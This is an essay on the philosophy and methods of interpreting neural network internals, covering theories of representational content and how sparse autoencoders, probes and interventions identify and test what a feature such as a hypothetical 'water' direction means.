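Davidson and David Lewis started from a person's behaviour as a whole. On their view, called interpretationism, a person's states have whatever contents the best overall interpretation of the person gives them. Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets speakers of an unknown language and has to work out what they believe and what their words mean together. To do this, the interpreter must assume that the speakers are mostly right and reasonable, which is known as the principle of charity. Lewis added that good interpretations favour natural categories, such as water, over artificial ones, such as "water before 2100 and gin afterwards".

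To apply this to W, we would look at everything else the model does. If it warns drivers about gin and never recommends gin for baby formula, it would be uncharitable to suppose that it mistakes gin for water whenever W is active. We should conclude that W means something like "clear drinkable liquid". If the model does recommend gin for baby formula, we have more reason to say that W means water and that the model is mistaking gin for water. No single test settles what W means, because further behaviour can always make a different interpretation better overall.

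The theory is hard to apply to W, though. Davidson and Lewis were interpreting agents with beliefs and desires, so we would first have to treat the model as an agent and then work out what W contributes to its beliefs. Two interpretations might explain the model's behaviour equally well but assign different roles to its internal states.

### How training data could anchor an output

Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) tells the story of Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit has given her a credit score of 550. Lucie asks what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her a diagram of ten layers with 128 neurons each, but nothing in it is obviously connected with credit. With different training data, the same program could have learned to predict people's politics or their favourite films.

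The training history is more helpful. Programmers gave the network millions of old cases scored by human credit assessors, and training adjusted the weights to bring the network's outputs closer to those scores. Cappelen and Dever use this history to adapt Kripke's account of names to machine learning. They think philosophers have described how names are given and passed on in terms that are too specific to humans, and that an AI system does not need intentions to take part in either process. The old cases could then connect the scores to creditworthiness, as samples of water connect the word "water" to water, and the trained weights would preserve that connection when the network scores Lucie. Her 550 would be about her creditworthiness even if nobody can follow the calculation, and it would be wrong if she is a good risk.

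However, old cases can be samples of more than one property, just as a glass of water is also a sample of a drink. The people with low scores were poor credit risks, but they were also people the assessors considered poor risks. Suppose the assessors had marked down everyone from one district, including those who always paid on time. A network trained on their scores would do the same. A low score for a reliable payer from that district is an error if the training anchored the network's output to creditworthiness, but correct if it anchored the output to the assessors' opinion.

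W is also harder to anchor than SmartCredit's output, because nobody scores W during training. Lucie points to a neuron in the middle of the network whose output begins with 13,483 and asks what that number means. The bank replies that it means nothing by itself. Cappelen and Dever hold that a system can denote whatever is the dominant causal source of the relevant information in its training data. If this principle extends to W, then W might denote water, since water is plausibly the main reason people write about water. The principle works less well where many things share a label. Millions of people are called Muhammad, and if most of the text using the name was written because of a famous boxer, a chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) raise this objection in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*.

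### The world or human descriptions of it

The question about SmartCredit's assessors applies to language models in general. They learn from text, and image models learn largely from photographs that people chose to take. *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, a conference abstract, warns that the states of such networks might represent only human representations. In that case W would be about how people write about water. W responds directly to words and only indirectly to water, just as the magnet inside Dretske's bacteria responds directly to a magnetic field and only indirectly to oxygen.

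Stevan Harnad (1990) raised this worry by asking whether someone who knew no language could learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more Chinese. He called this the symbol grounding problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière call the version for neural networks, which work with lists of numbers instead of symbols, the vector grounding problem. They argue that connecting one representation to another cannot solve it, even if the other comes from a camera or a microphone. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. Its representations of words would be connected to sights and sounds, but it would have learned only from recordings of people's interactions with the world, not from any of its own.

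Coelho Mollo and Millière offer a teleosemantic solution. The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions: a state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. Text lets a model's states meet the first condition indirectly, because the people who write it perceive and act in the world. In a post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people also depend on indirect links, as when they learn about quarks from books. For the second condition, the two rely mainly on fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. When this training favours accurate answers, it preserves states that help the model get the facts right. They suggest more tentatively that predicting text may be enough in some narrow domains, such as board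 games, where keeping track of the board helps predict the next move.

Williams also thinks the kind of training matters. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but the news has not spread and most people still write "Warsaw". Answering "Warsaw" is then a success for a model whose only task is to predict text, but a failure for a model whose task is to answer truthfully. He leaves open the possibility that predictors can represent the world, because a predictor might represent the real capitals as a step towards predicting what people write.

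Fine-tuning does not entirely remove the difficulty, since human raters can reward only what they believe to be true. Raters who had not heard about Kraków would reward "Warsaw". Where their beliefs are accurate, training for truth and training for agreement with the raters have the same effect, and it is not obvious which gives W its function. According to the conference abstract, a defender of grounding must similarly show that training selects states for their fit with the world rather than with human representations of it. Coelho Mollo and Millière's more recent examples are less vulnerable to this problem. Some robots run on models trained on images, language and movements together, and whether a robot picks up a cup depends on the cup, not on a rater's opinion.

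Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, objects to making reference depend on fine-tuning. If a model already performed so well that fine-tuning left its weights unchanged, there would be two identical models, only one of which had states that refer to the world. He finds this absurd, especially since developers copy models all the time. A teleosemanticist could accept the result, since a perfect forgery of a banknote also differs from a real one only in its history. But then researchers who have only the finished weights could not find out what W means.

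Søgaard holds that language models refer in more than one way. Proper names refer through chains of communication, as on Kripke's account, while colour words refer through the structure of the model's internal states. To support the second claim, he notes that words are arranged similarly enough in activation space across languages for researchers to extract bilingual dictionaries without any translated examples. He calls this weak reference because it connects the model's states to another representation of the world rather than to the world itself. Weak reference improves on pure word statistics, but it still does not connect W directly to water. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that reference to the world is what matters, but argues that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved.

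### Whether there is any meaning to get right

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the assumption that a language model's outputs mean anything. Their argument begins with ambiguous words. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". What she said seems false, even though everyone else can see that there is a cricket bat in the window, so her intention must have helped to determine what "bat" meant. They argue that all words need intentions in this way, because a sound or a mark could belong to any number of possible languages. The intention need not be conscious, as long as Sita's concept of the animal, rather than her concept of the sports equipment, explains her choice of word.

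They then argue that language models lack even these modest intentions. Before a model processes a text, a separate program splits it into common strings of letters and gives each string a number. "Bat" gets the same number in a story about caves and in a cricket report. Nothing about the numbers marks them as language, and networks of the same design also process images and proteins. Readers find meaning in the output only by pretending that a competent speaker produced it, as they might if an ant's trail in the sand happened to spell a sentence.

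The argument from the numbering of words does not show that this also holds for internal states. If it does, W means nothing and no label for it can be correct. But the number for "bat" is the same in both texts only at the input. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe how language models then build representations that depend on the surrounding words, so the later activations for "bat" can differ between the cave and the cricket match. If one of these states explains why the model goes on to write about wings, it begins to look like the sort of concept that Hattiangadi and Schoubye require of Sita. Experiments on the later layers would have to settle whether it is one.

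Another of their arguments does not depend on how the text is split. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English and whose texts have the same statistics, but whose words have entirely different meanings. A model trained on those texts would end up with the same weights as one trained on English, so the weights seem not to be sensitive to meaning. However, Putnam's speaker and his double on Twin Earth are also alike on the inside, and their words still refer to the different liquids around them. Cappelen and Dever can likewise say that the two models' words refer to different things, because their training texts have different causes.

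The argument is more damaging to a pure conceptual role theory, which doesn't use outside causes to fix meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye illustrate this with the word "and". A statement of the form "A and B" is true only when both parts are true. An electrical circuit that switches on only when both its inputs are on has the same structure, but it doesn't make statements. So the pattern of connections can't be the whole meaning of "and".

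### Verdicts on W

The table applies these theories to the W described earlier, which is active on rivers, taps and gin and inactive on "water under the bridge". Its entries depend on the assumptions that W improved the model's predictions on water and worsened them on gin during training, and that at least some of W's states can be about the world, not just about text.

| Theory | What W means | Is its activation on gin an error? | What would change the verdict |
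|---|---|---|---|
| Covariation | Water or gin | No | Further tests in which gin does not reliably activate W |
| Fodor's comparison of links | Water, if gin activates W only because water does | Yes, on that condition | Gin still activates W after water has stopped doing so |
| Teleosemantics, including Shea's account | Water | Yes | Training records in which W helped equally with gin |
| Conceptual role | Whatever concept has the same connections as W | Yes if W leads to rain and ice, no if it leads only to pouring and sipping | A different pattern of connections |
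| Structural correspondence | Whatever holds the matching place in the structure that the network exploits | Yes if that structure is one of substances, no if it is one of drinks | An experiment that adjusts the two matches separately |
| Interpretationism | Whatever makes best sense of the model's behaviour as a whole | No if the model otherwise treats gin as alcohol, yes if it treats gin as water | More of the model's behaviour |
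| Anchoring by training data | The main cause of the texts that shaped W, probably water | Yes | Evidence that those texts had a different main cause |
| No meaning without intentions | Nothing | Neither an error nor correct | Evidence that the model has the required intentions |

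## Finding the internal state that carries a concept

Each of these theories takes W as given. Lavoisier could test Priestley's claims because he could make the same gas again, and a laboratory testing a claim about W must likewise be able to identify W again. Two laboratories with the same model can share W's list of numbers, but that list may depend as much on the method that produced it as on the network. If a second run of the method divides the same activations differently, W may not be a unit that the network uses. A surprising result on steam or gin could then be due to a badly drawn boundary rather than a wrong label.

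### Activations as sums of directions

Most of the search for such units relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network's activations are a sum of directions, one for each feature present in the input. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write it as

f(x) = Az(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

Here x is an input, such as a sentence, and f(x) is the list of d activations the network produces for it. Each aᵢ is a direction, also a list of d numbers, and zᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i on x, which is zero or positive. M is the number of features, z(x) lists their activations, and A is a table with the M directions as its columns. For a headline about Novak Djokovic winning Wimbledon, the active features might include tennis, Djokovic, England and a championship match.

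Concepts far outnumber the few thousand numbers in f(x), so M is much larger than d. As a result, the equation alone does not determine which features are active. Suppose activations are points on a map, and three features point east, north and north-east. A point one kilometre east and one kilometre north could be the sum of the east and north features, or it could be the north-east feature alone. If at most one feature can be active at a time, it must be the north-east feature. The hypothesis therefore includes sparsity, the assumption that at most K features are active on any one input, where K is small.

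An SAE tries to work out the directions and the activations from examples of f(x). Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, give the usual training objective. If h is a list of activations from the network, the SAE first computes feature activations z from h. It then computes a reconstruction ĥ = b + Dz, and training reduces

L = average of [ ‖h − ĥ‖² + λΩ(z) ]

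The average runs over the training examples. D is the learned dictionary, with one column for each feature, and b is a fixed offset. ‖h − ĥ‖² is the squared distance between the activations and their reconstruction. Ω(z) is a penalty that encourages the SAE to use few features, and λ sets its weight. Some SAEs, called TopK, omit the penalty and keep only the k largest feature activations. In either case, people choose how many features the dictionary has and how many can be active at once, either directly through k or indirectly through λ.

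L does not measure whether the columns of D are directions that the network uses. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained SAEs on artificial activations built from 50 known features, about 11 of them active at a time. An SAE with an average of 11 active features recovered the true ones, but an SAE with an average of 5 mixed features that tended to occur together. The second SAE's reconstruction error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true features under the same limit, so training favors the mixed features. In a smaller experiment, an SAE that started at the true features moved away from them during training. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in common use allow too few active features.

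The same thing could happen to W. Texts about water often mention glasses, so an SAE with too tight a limit might add a little of the "glass" direction to W. Strengthening W would then make the model write about glasses, and a conceptual role theorist might wrongly conclude that the network's concept was closer to "drink" than to "water".

### Features that split, vanish or change

An SAE with a larger dictionary can replace a broad feature with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Anthropic trained SAEs of several sizes on its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Peng and colleagues recount that a smaller one had a broad feature for San Francisco, while a larger one had features for particular places there, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio. This makes it hard to say whether "the San Francisco feature" was ever a unit of the network or just a product of the dictionary's small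 size.

In absorption, a specific feature activates in place of a general one. Suppose a model has a water direction and a steam direction, and both have an activation of 2 on a passage about a turbine. An SAE can produce the same sum with one feature, also at 2, whose direction is the water direction plus the steam direction. The SAE then uses one active feature instead of two, and its "water" feature stays at zero whenever the text is about steam. If W is that "water" feature, its inactivity on the turbine passage is not evidence that the network doesn't treat steam as water. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly warn against assuming that information is absent because a feature is inactive.

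The features an SAE finds depend even on its seed, the setting that determines the random numbers its training starts from. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seeds. With about 131,000 features and activations from one part of Llama 3 8B, different seeds shared only 30% of the features. The seed also mattered in several layers of three language models, and it affected TopK SAEs more than a common type that uses a sparsity penalty. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of what the model uses. This is pragmatism about vehicles, whereas the pragmatism described earlier was about contents.

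The 30% figure counts every feature equally, but the features that recur matter more. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in an independently trained SAE. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text. In artificial data, SAEs with different seeds also found the same small subspace, such as a plane, but divided it into different directions. In such a case, other laboratories could find the plane again, but there would be no point in arguing over what one of the directions means, because the directions vary with the seed.

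Some concepts may not correspond to single directions. The days of the week repeat, so a model might arrange them in a circle, with Sunday between Saturday and Monday. An SAE could cover the circle with several directions, and a label such as "Tuesday" for one of them would describe only an arc of the circle that actually carries the concept. Lamsiyah and colleagues survey methods that look for subspaces and curved surfaces rather than single directions. Peng and colleagues reply that such shapes are compatible with separate features, since features can produce a curve by being active together in a regular pattern. They found small sets of features that reproduce the shapes formed by dates and by colours.

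Another worry is that an SAE might find features that people can easily label in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models and on versions with random weights. In many settings, the random networks' features got similar automated scores for how easy they were to explain, and reconstructed the activations about as well. One possible reason is that even a random network passes on some information about which words it received. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has found something the network learned to compute, though the features of trained networks may still be meaningful. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results with randomised networks and measuring how abstract a feature is.

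### The strong feature hypothesis

In 2024 Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, questioned whether there is a complete set of such units to find. He accepted that networks represent many things as directions, but criticized the strong feature hypothesis, the view that a network computes only with such directions and that each has a single meaning people can understand. If that were true, a long enough catalogue of features would completely describe the network.

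One of his objections is that the world does not come divided into simple concepts. It isn't clear whether "dog" is simple or a compound of all the breeds, and using a bigger dictionary does not answer the question. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes with three colour features and three shape features. A dictionary with room for nine features might instead learn one for each combination, such as "red circle", and a large enough dictionary could devote a feature to every training example. Adding features in this way would not help anyone understand how the network works.

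Smith also pointed out that a state can have a definite function without representing anything in the input or output. A program that repeats a step five times needs a counter, but no list of the program's inputs would reveal what the counter is for. Researchers who name features by reading the texts that activate them would miss such states. They might also infer a feature's general meaning from the texts that activate it most, even though it does something broader on other texts. In small Pythia models, Smith found features that helped track whether a noun was singular or plural, although the texts that activated them most suggested something more specific.

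His most far-reaching objection is that a system may know something that no particular internal state carries. A chess program may choose one move over another by searching through many possible continuations, although no part of it represents why the move is better. Smith drew on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's point that some knowledge must be tacit in this way. A stored rule needs something to apply it, and if that always required another stored rule, the chain would never end. If a model's grasp of water were tacit, "the model represents water" might be a fair description of the whole system, but a search for W would fail.

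These objections count more against a complete catalogue of features than against any particular feature, and Smith did not claim that they invalidated existing work. He also identified a test for the stronger versions of the hypothesis. If there is a true set of features, wide and well-tuned SAEs should converge on it, but he said he knew of no evidence that they did, even in toy models.

### The case for atomic features

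Peng and colleagues offer evidence of convergence. They call the features in the linear representation hypothesis atomic and leave aside whether each has a meaning people can understand. They first ask when A and z are the only possible description of a network's activations.

Their uniqueness theorem assumes that f(x) = Az(x) holds exactly, with at most K active features. It also assumes that different combinations of up to K features never produce nearly the same activations. The third assumption, richness, is that every set of K features occurs together on some inputs, with enough variety in their strengths. Under these assumptions, no other exact description uses fewer active features, and any other with the same total number of features needs more of them active at once. A description with fewer total features needs at least 2K active on some inputs. If no input requires more than 30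 atomic features, a smaller dictionary must have at least 60 active on some inputs.

Richness is a strong assumption. Smith's coloured shapes violate it if every shape is fully coloured, because "red" and "circle" then always have the same strengths and a single "red circle" feature can replace them. Once the strengths vary independently, no single direction can match all the combinations. But richness also requires incompatible features, such as "entirely in capitals" and "entirely in lower case", to occur together. The theorem describes an idealised network, and by itself gives no reason to think real networks have atomic features.

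To make contact with real SAEs, which are too small and reconstruct activations only approximately, Peng and colleagues prove what they call the recovery principle. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atomic feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all the features after the m most common. An SAE with m features, the right sparsity and close to the lowest possible error will approximately recover every feature for which

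pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so larger SAEs recover the common features and add rarer ones.

Their intuition is that an efficient vocabulary has little room for invented words. Someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day might save effort with a single word for the pair, but would then need a clumsy phrase for a tree on its own. The combined word is inefficient only if trees and pavements sometimes appear separately. The principle therefore assumes that, for any two features, each is sometimes active without the other. No SAE could separate two features that always occurred together. If a model's texts never mentioned water without using the word "water", an SAE could not give the substance and the word separate features.

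Steam and water violate this assumption because steam is always water. A third theorem covers such hierarchies, in which a general "parent" feature is active whenever one of its "children" is. It guarantees that a large enough SAE has features that are active on nearly the same inputs as the parent and each child. The theorem relies on the child sometimes being more active than the parent to exclude absorption. Suppose steam has an activation of 3 and water has an activation of 2. A feature that combined the two directions would need an activation of 3 to account for the steam. The water feature would then need an activation of 2 − 3 = −1, but SAE activations cannot be negative. Whether absorption disappears from large SAEs therefore depends partly on how strongly real features are active.

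Peng and colleagues derive three predictions:

1. Many features in a small SAE have matches in every larger SAE trained on the same data.
2. SAEs trained on different data share many features.
3. Large enough SAEs recover both parents and children, so a general feature that has split should eventually return.

They tested these on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one list of numbers, which a search engine, for example, can compare with other lists to find similar texts. For each model, they trained nine SAEs on embeddings of 90 million texts, doubling the number of features each time from 512 to 131,072. They counted two features as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

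When Peng and colleagues compared feature directions, 72.6% of the Gemini features and 69.4% of the Nemotron features in the SAEs with 4,096 features had matches in all five larger SAEs. When they compared which texts activated the features, and how strongly, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%. Features active on more texts were more likely to persist, as the recovery principle implies.

For the second prediction, they trained SAEs with 16,384 features on different collections of texts. One pair, for example, separated the datasets built from Wikipedia from the rest. Between 26% and 59% of the features matched across collections. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which data vary most, at most 15% matched, and typically about 1%. So similarity between the collections does not by itself explain why so many SAE features match.

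They tested the third with labelled examples of word beginnings, places and biological species. The two largest SAEs had the best average recovery at every level of the hierarchies. The table shows what share of the inputs with each two-letter beginning activated the Gemini feature for inputs beginning with "a".

| Features in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
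| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The SAE with 2,048 features had separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as", each of which included part of the general "a" direction. The SAE with 131,072 features had both the general feature and the specific ones. But it could have 128 active features at a time, while the two smaller SAEs could have 32. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs more active features, the dip disappeared. They suggest that splitting may result mainly from too low a limit on active features, which fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's findings.

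The experiments are stronger evidence that features are stable than that the theory is correct. The recovery principle guarantees only a small part of what Peng and colleagues observed. If the most common feature is four times as common as the second, nine times as common as the third, and so on, the guaranteed number grows only with the square root of m. For m = 4,096, the square root is 64, multiplied by an unknown constant, whereas nearly 3,000 features persisted. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is weak and report that SAEs in simulations recover many more features than the guaranteed number. The theory predicts only that "many" features will match, so a somewhat lower figure would not have refuted it.

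The results also don't contradict Paulo and Belrose's 30% figure. It comes from a dictionary of about 131,000 features, which has room for many rare ones, and the recovery principle gives its weakest guarantee for rare features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features mostly respond to rare patterns, which is consistent with this explanation.

It is less clear whether the results apply to the inner layers of a chat model. An embedding is a model's final output, so no later layer uses it, whereas W matters because later layers may rely on it. Peng and colleagues suggest studying a language model's intermediate activations next. Until someone repeats the tests on those, the evidence only concerns which directions describe a model's output efficiently. The network might use other units to compute that output.

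Finding a stable vehicle also doesn't settle what it represents. One feature in the Gemini SAE with 4,096 features was active on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* toy franchise. The largest SAE had separate features for these, so a laboratory that had labelled the original feature "transformation" would have given one name to a mixture of concepts. Finding better vehicles can correct such mistakes. But even if W appeared in every SAE, regardless of the SAE's size and training data, it could still stand for H2O, clear drinkable liquids or the word "water".

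### When two patterns count as the same state

Nicholas Shea discussed what counts as a vehicle in a 2007 article on connectionist systems, an older name for neural networks. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, he proposed that the vehicles in some of these networks are clusters of activation patterns in a hidden layer, which lies between the input and the output. On this view, a network that produces similar activation patterns for many passages about rivers has one vehicle for them, even if no two patterns are identical.

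In *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, Mace quotes his four criteria for sorting patterns into vehicles. The sorting should capture something about the mechanism the network uses to perform its task. It should ignore the details of particular weights and activations, and it should allow different networks trained on the same task to share vehicles. It should also help explain why the network succeeds on examples it wasn't trained on. SAE features meet the second and third criteria fairly well, since a direction covers many individual patterns and Peng and colleagues found thousands of features shared by their two models. Persistence across dictionaries doesn't show that features meet the first and fourth, because a direction can summarize the activations efficiently without being part of how the network works.

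Some philosophers hold that vehicles are real even if contents are only a useful way of talking. They point out that neuroscientists find the same patterns of activity again at different times, in different animals and with different instruments. Mace, writing about brains, replies that this assumes a standard for when two patterns are the same. If a group of neurons carries a memory, the vehicle might be the arrangement of the active neurons, their connections to one another or the cells they send signals to. Requiring an exact match would be too strict, because connections change from moment to moment. Neuroscientists therefore coarse-grain by averaging recordings, smoothing them or accepting any similar activity in roughly the same region. The results are useful, but coarse-graining can treat distinct vehicles as one or discard the detail that matters.

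Better instruments would not obviously help, because neuroscientists would already have to know which patterns are real vehicles to check that an instrument detects them. Mace compares this to Chang's problem with thermometers. Neuroscientists could instead manipulate a pattern and see whether behaviour changes, but present methods affect too much of the brain at once to show which part of the pattern is responsible. Mace concludes that coarse-graining justifies the way neuroscientists work but not the claim that the vehicles they identify are real.

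Much of this difficulty disappears in an artificial network. Researchers can record every activation, run the same input again, copy the network exactly, and change one direction while leaving the rest alone. Re-identifying W within one finished model is therefore trivial. By running more experiments, they can also find out exactly which parts of a pattern are necessary for an effect, which brain researchers cannot yet do.

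Even with a complete record of the numbers, someone still has to choose which ones belong together and whether the unit is a direction, a plane or a cluster. This choice is harder when the network changes. After more training, W's old list of numbers may no longer be the best match for its successor, so someone has to decide how similar is similar enough. Peng and colleagues' threshold of 0.7 counts two directions as the same even if they are about 45 degrees apart. That is far closer than chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, where most directions are nearly at right angles, but it still allows real differences. Their two ways of matching the Gemini features also gave different results for the same dictionaries.

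In some cases, recording more activations cannot identify which concept a feature carries. In the turbine passage, water and steam are both at 2. The activations would be the same if water were at 4 and the second feature, still at 2, had the direction "steam minus water". Peng and colleagues show that such a substitution is possible on every input whenever one feature is active only if the other is. Both versions of the second feature are active on exactly the same texts, but one seems to carry the concept of steam and the other the concept of whatever distinguishes steam from other water. To choose between them, experimenters would have to find out which direction the later layers respond to, and a later layer may respond to both.

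## Testing what an internal state means

After a laboratory learns which direction the later layers respond to, it still has to find out what that direction stands for. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a feature's label as a hypothesis, which can be about either the inputs that activate the feature or its contribution to the model's output. If W stands for H2O, it should be active on passages about steam, and strengthening it should make the model more likely to write about rain or ice.

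### A procedure for testing an attribution

One way to test an attribution has six steps:

1. State the content precisely enough that some result would count against it. "Related to water" is too vague, because steam, gin and the phrase "water under the bridge" all qualify.
2. Name rival contents that fit the evidence so far, such as "clear drinkable liquid" and "the word 'water'".
3. Find inputs on which the rivals disagree.
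4. Write down how often each rival predicts that the state will be active on those inputs, then run the network and compare.
5. Intervene on the state, for instance by suppressing it.
6. Check whether the model's behaviour changes in the way the attribution predicts.

The third step uses hard negatives, which are inputs that closely resemble the positive examples but lack the property in the label. For the label "H2O", a passage about gin is a hard negative and a passage about tax law is an easy one. Lamsiyah and colleagues consider a label weakly supported if it rests only on selected texts that activate the feature, better supported if it predicts activations on new texts, and better still if those texts include hard negatives and the label doesn't fit similar features equally well. They add that a test should vary only what the label treats as irrelevant. If W stands for the substance,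 it should stay active when an experimenter replaces "water" with "H2O", but there is no reason to expect this if W stands for the word.

### How strong the evidence about W could be

Suppose a laboratory collects 20 passages about ice and steam. If W stands for H2O, the laboratory expects it to be active on about 90% of them, allowing for some misfires. If W stands for any clear drinkable liquid, the laboratory expects only about 20%, because a few passages mention a drink in passing. W turns out to be active on 16. (All these numbers are invented.)

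The likelihood ratio is the probability of this result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Each active passage favours "H2O" by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 to 1, and each inactive passage favours "clear drinkable liquid" by 0.8/0.1 = 8 to 1. If the passages are independent, we can multiply:

4.5¹⁶ ÷ 8⁴ ≈ 6.9 million

Someone who had started out thinking "clear drinkable liquid" a thousand times more likely should now favour "H2O" by about 6,900 to 1.

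That figure is less reliable than it looks. If the laboratory wrote only five passages and made four versions of each, and W responds alike to all four versions of a passage, then the 16 responses out of 20 count as only four out of five, and the ratio falls to 4.5⁴ ÷ 8, or about 51. The count also leaves out which passages W missed. If all four were about steam, "liquid or frozen water" might be a better label than "H2O". The 90% is also an assumption. Had W been active on only four passages, a defender of "H2O" could have kept the label and blamed absorption, as Quine would have expected.

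A larger problem is that the ratio compares only the contents on the list. W might instead stand for the topic of water, and be active whenever a passage is about water in some way. Passages about ice and steam usually are, so this content might also predict 90%, and the ratio between it and "H2O" would be 1. The laboratory would then have odds of millions to one in favour of a label that could still be wrong. To tell the two contents apart, it would need passages that involve H2O but are about something else, such as a recipe that includes steaming broccoli.

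Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available tests cannot distinguish. They compare this to having two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at the filings or weighing them will never reveal the difference, but a magnet will. Collecting more passages about ice and steam would not distinguish the hypotheses, just as weighing the filings more accurately would not show which one is magnetised.

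### Information, use and misrepresentation

The tests so far concern only when W is active. Even if W tracked H2O perfectly, the rest of the network might not use it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three conditions that philosophers widely accept for representation and turns each into an experiment.

The first condition is that the activations carry information about the property. If Z is the property and h is the list of activations, the information they share is

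I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and H(Z | h) is what remains once we know the activations. A probe's average loss on new inputs is at least H(Z | h), so a low loss guarantees a certain amount of information. If half the passages are about water, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with an average loss of 0.3 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits about whether a passage is about water.

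Information alone can't make a state wrong, which is the disjunction problem again. *Use and usability* (2026) gives the example of someone who puts on prisms that shift what they see and at first reaches to the left for an object on the right. Their internal states carry as much information about the object's position as anyone else's, so a lack of information can't explain the mistake.

Harding's second condition is that the network uses the information about the property. To test this, an experimenter removes that information from the activations, leaves everything else in them unchanged, and checks whether the output gets worse. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers process the activations, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for those layers. The intervention succeeds if the predictions of every plausible probe for the property become less certain, while those of probes for other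 properties stay nearly the same.

Removing the state must also make the output worse in the expected way. After "the man with the children", a model might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If a state carries the information that the subject is singular, removing that state should move both probabilities towards 50%. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, its prediction may be worse, but it still treats the subject as singular.

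The third condition is that the state could misrepresent the property. Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suspects that BERT has represented "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher changes the activations until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, again leaving other properties alone. If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original state had misrepresented the word.

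We could apply the same test to W's activations on gin. Shea's account depended on how W affected predictions during training, but we can run this test with only the finished model. If suppressing W on passages about gin improves the model's predictions, the activations there were probably errors. But the result may depend on the task. An activation that helps the model predict "pour" could make its answer worse when a user asks which liquids are safe for a baby. Harding's account is explicitly relative to a task that the experimenter specifies.

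The hardest part in practice is changing the information about one property without affecting anything else. One common method trains a linear probe for a property, deletes the directions that the probe relies on, and repeats this until no linear probe works. Harding points out that a non-linear probe may still recover the property afterwards, and that the deletion may have damaged information about other properties. Experimenters can't train a probe for every other property to check for such damage, but probes take little enough compute that they can check many.

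Harding allows that if no intervention can change one of two properties without changing the other, there may be no fact about which of them the state represents. But if researchers merely can't separate the properties with their present methods, they have shown only that their evidence doesn't settle which one the state represents. A better intervention might still separate them.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes similar conditions but doesn't tie representation to success. Yetman requires only that behaviour depend on the state in a way that fits its supposed content. Someone who reads a map of Toronto with the compass reversed will reliably go the wrong way but is still using the map as a map. Using it to soak up spilled milk would not count. On this view, a laboratory should not reject an attribution just because correcting the state fails to improve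 the model's performance.

### How an intervention can mislead

With an SAE, an experimenter can intervene on a single feature by changing its activation in the list z. But the SAE's reconstruction, b + Dz, differs from the network's activations h by an error, e = h − (b + Dz). If the experimenter changes z to z′ and replaces h with b + Dz′, this removes e as well as making the intended change. The output might then change even if the experimenter edits no feature (z′ = z).

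Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore give an edit that preserves the error:

h′ = b + Dz′ + e = h + D(z′ − z)

Raising W's activation from 2 to 5 now adds three times W's direction to h and changes nothing else. Other recommended precautions are comparing the result with equally large edits in other directions, using activation values that occur naturally, and measuring effects on unrelated behaviour. Even when the error is kept, the edited activations may not resemble any that the network would produce by itself.

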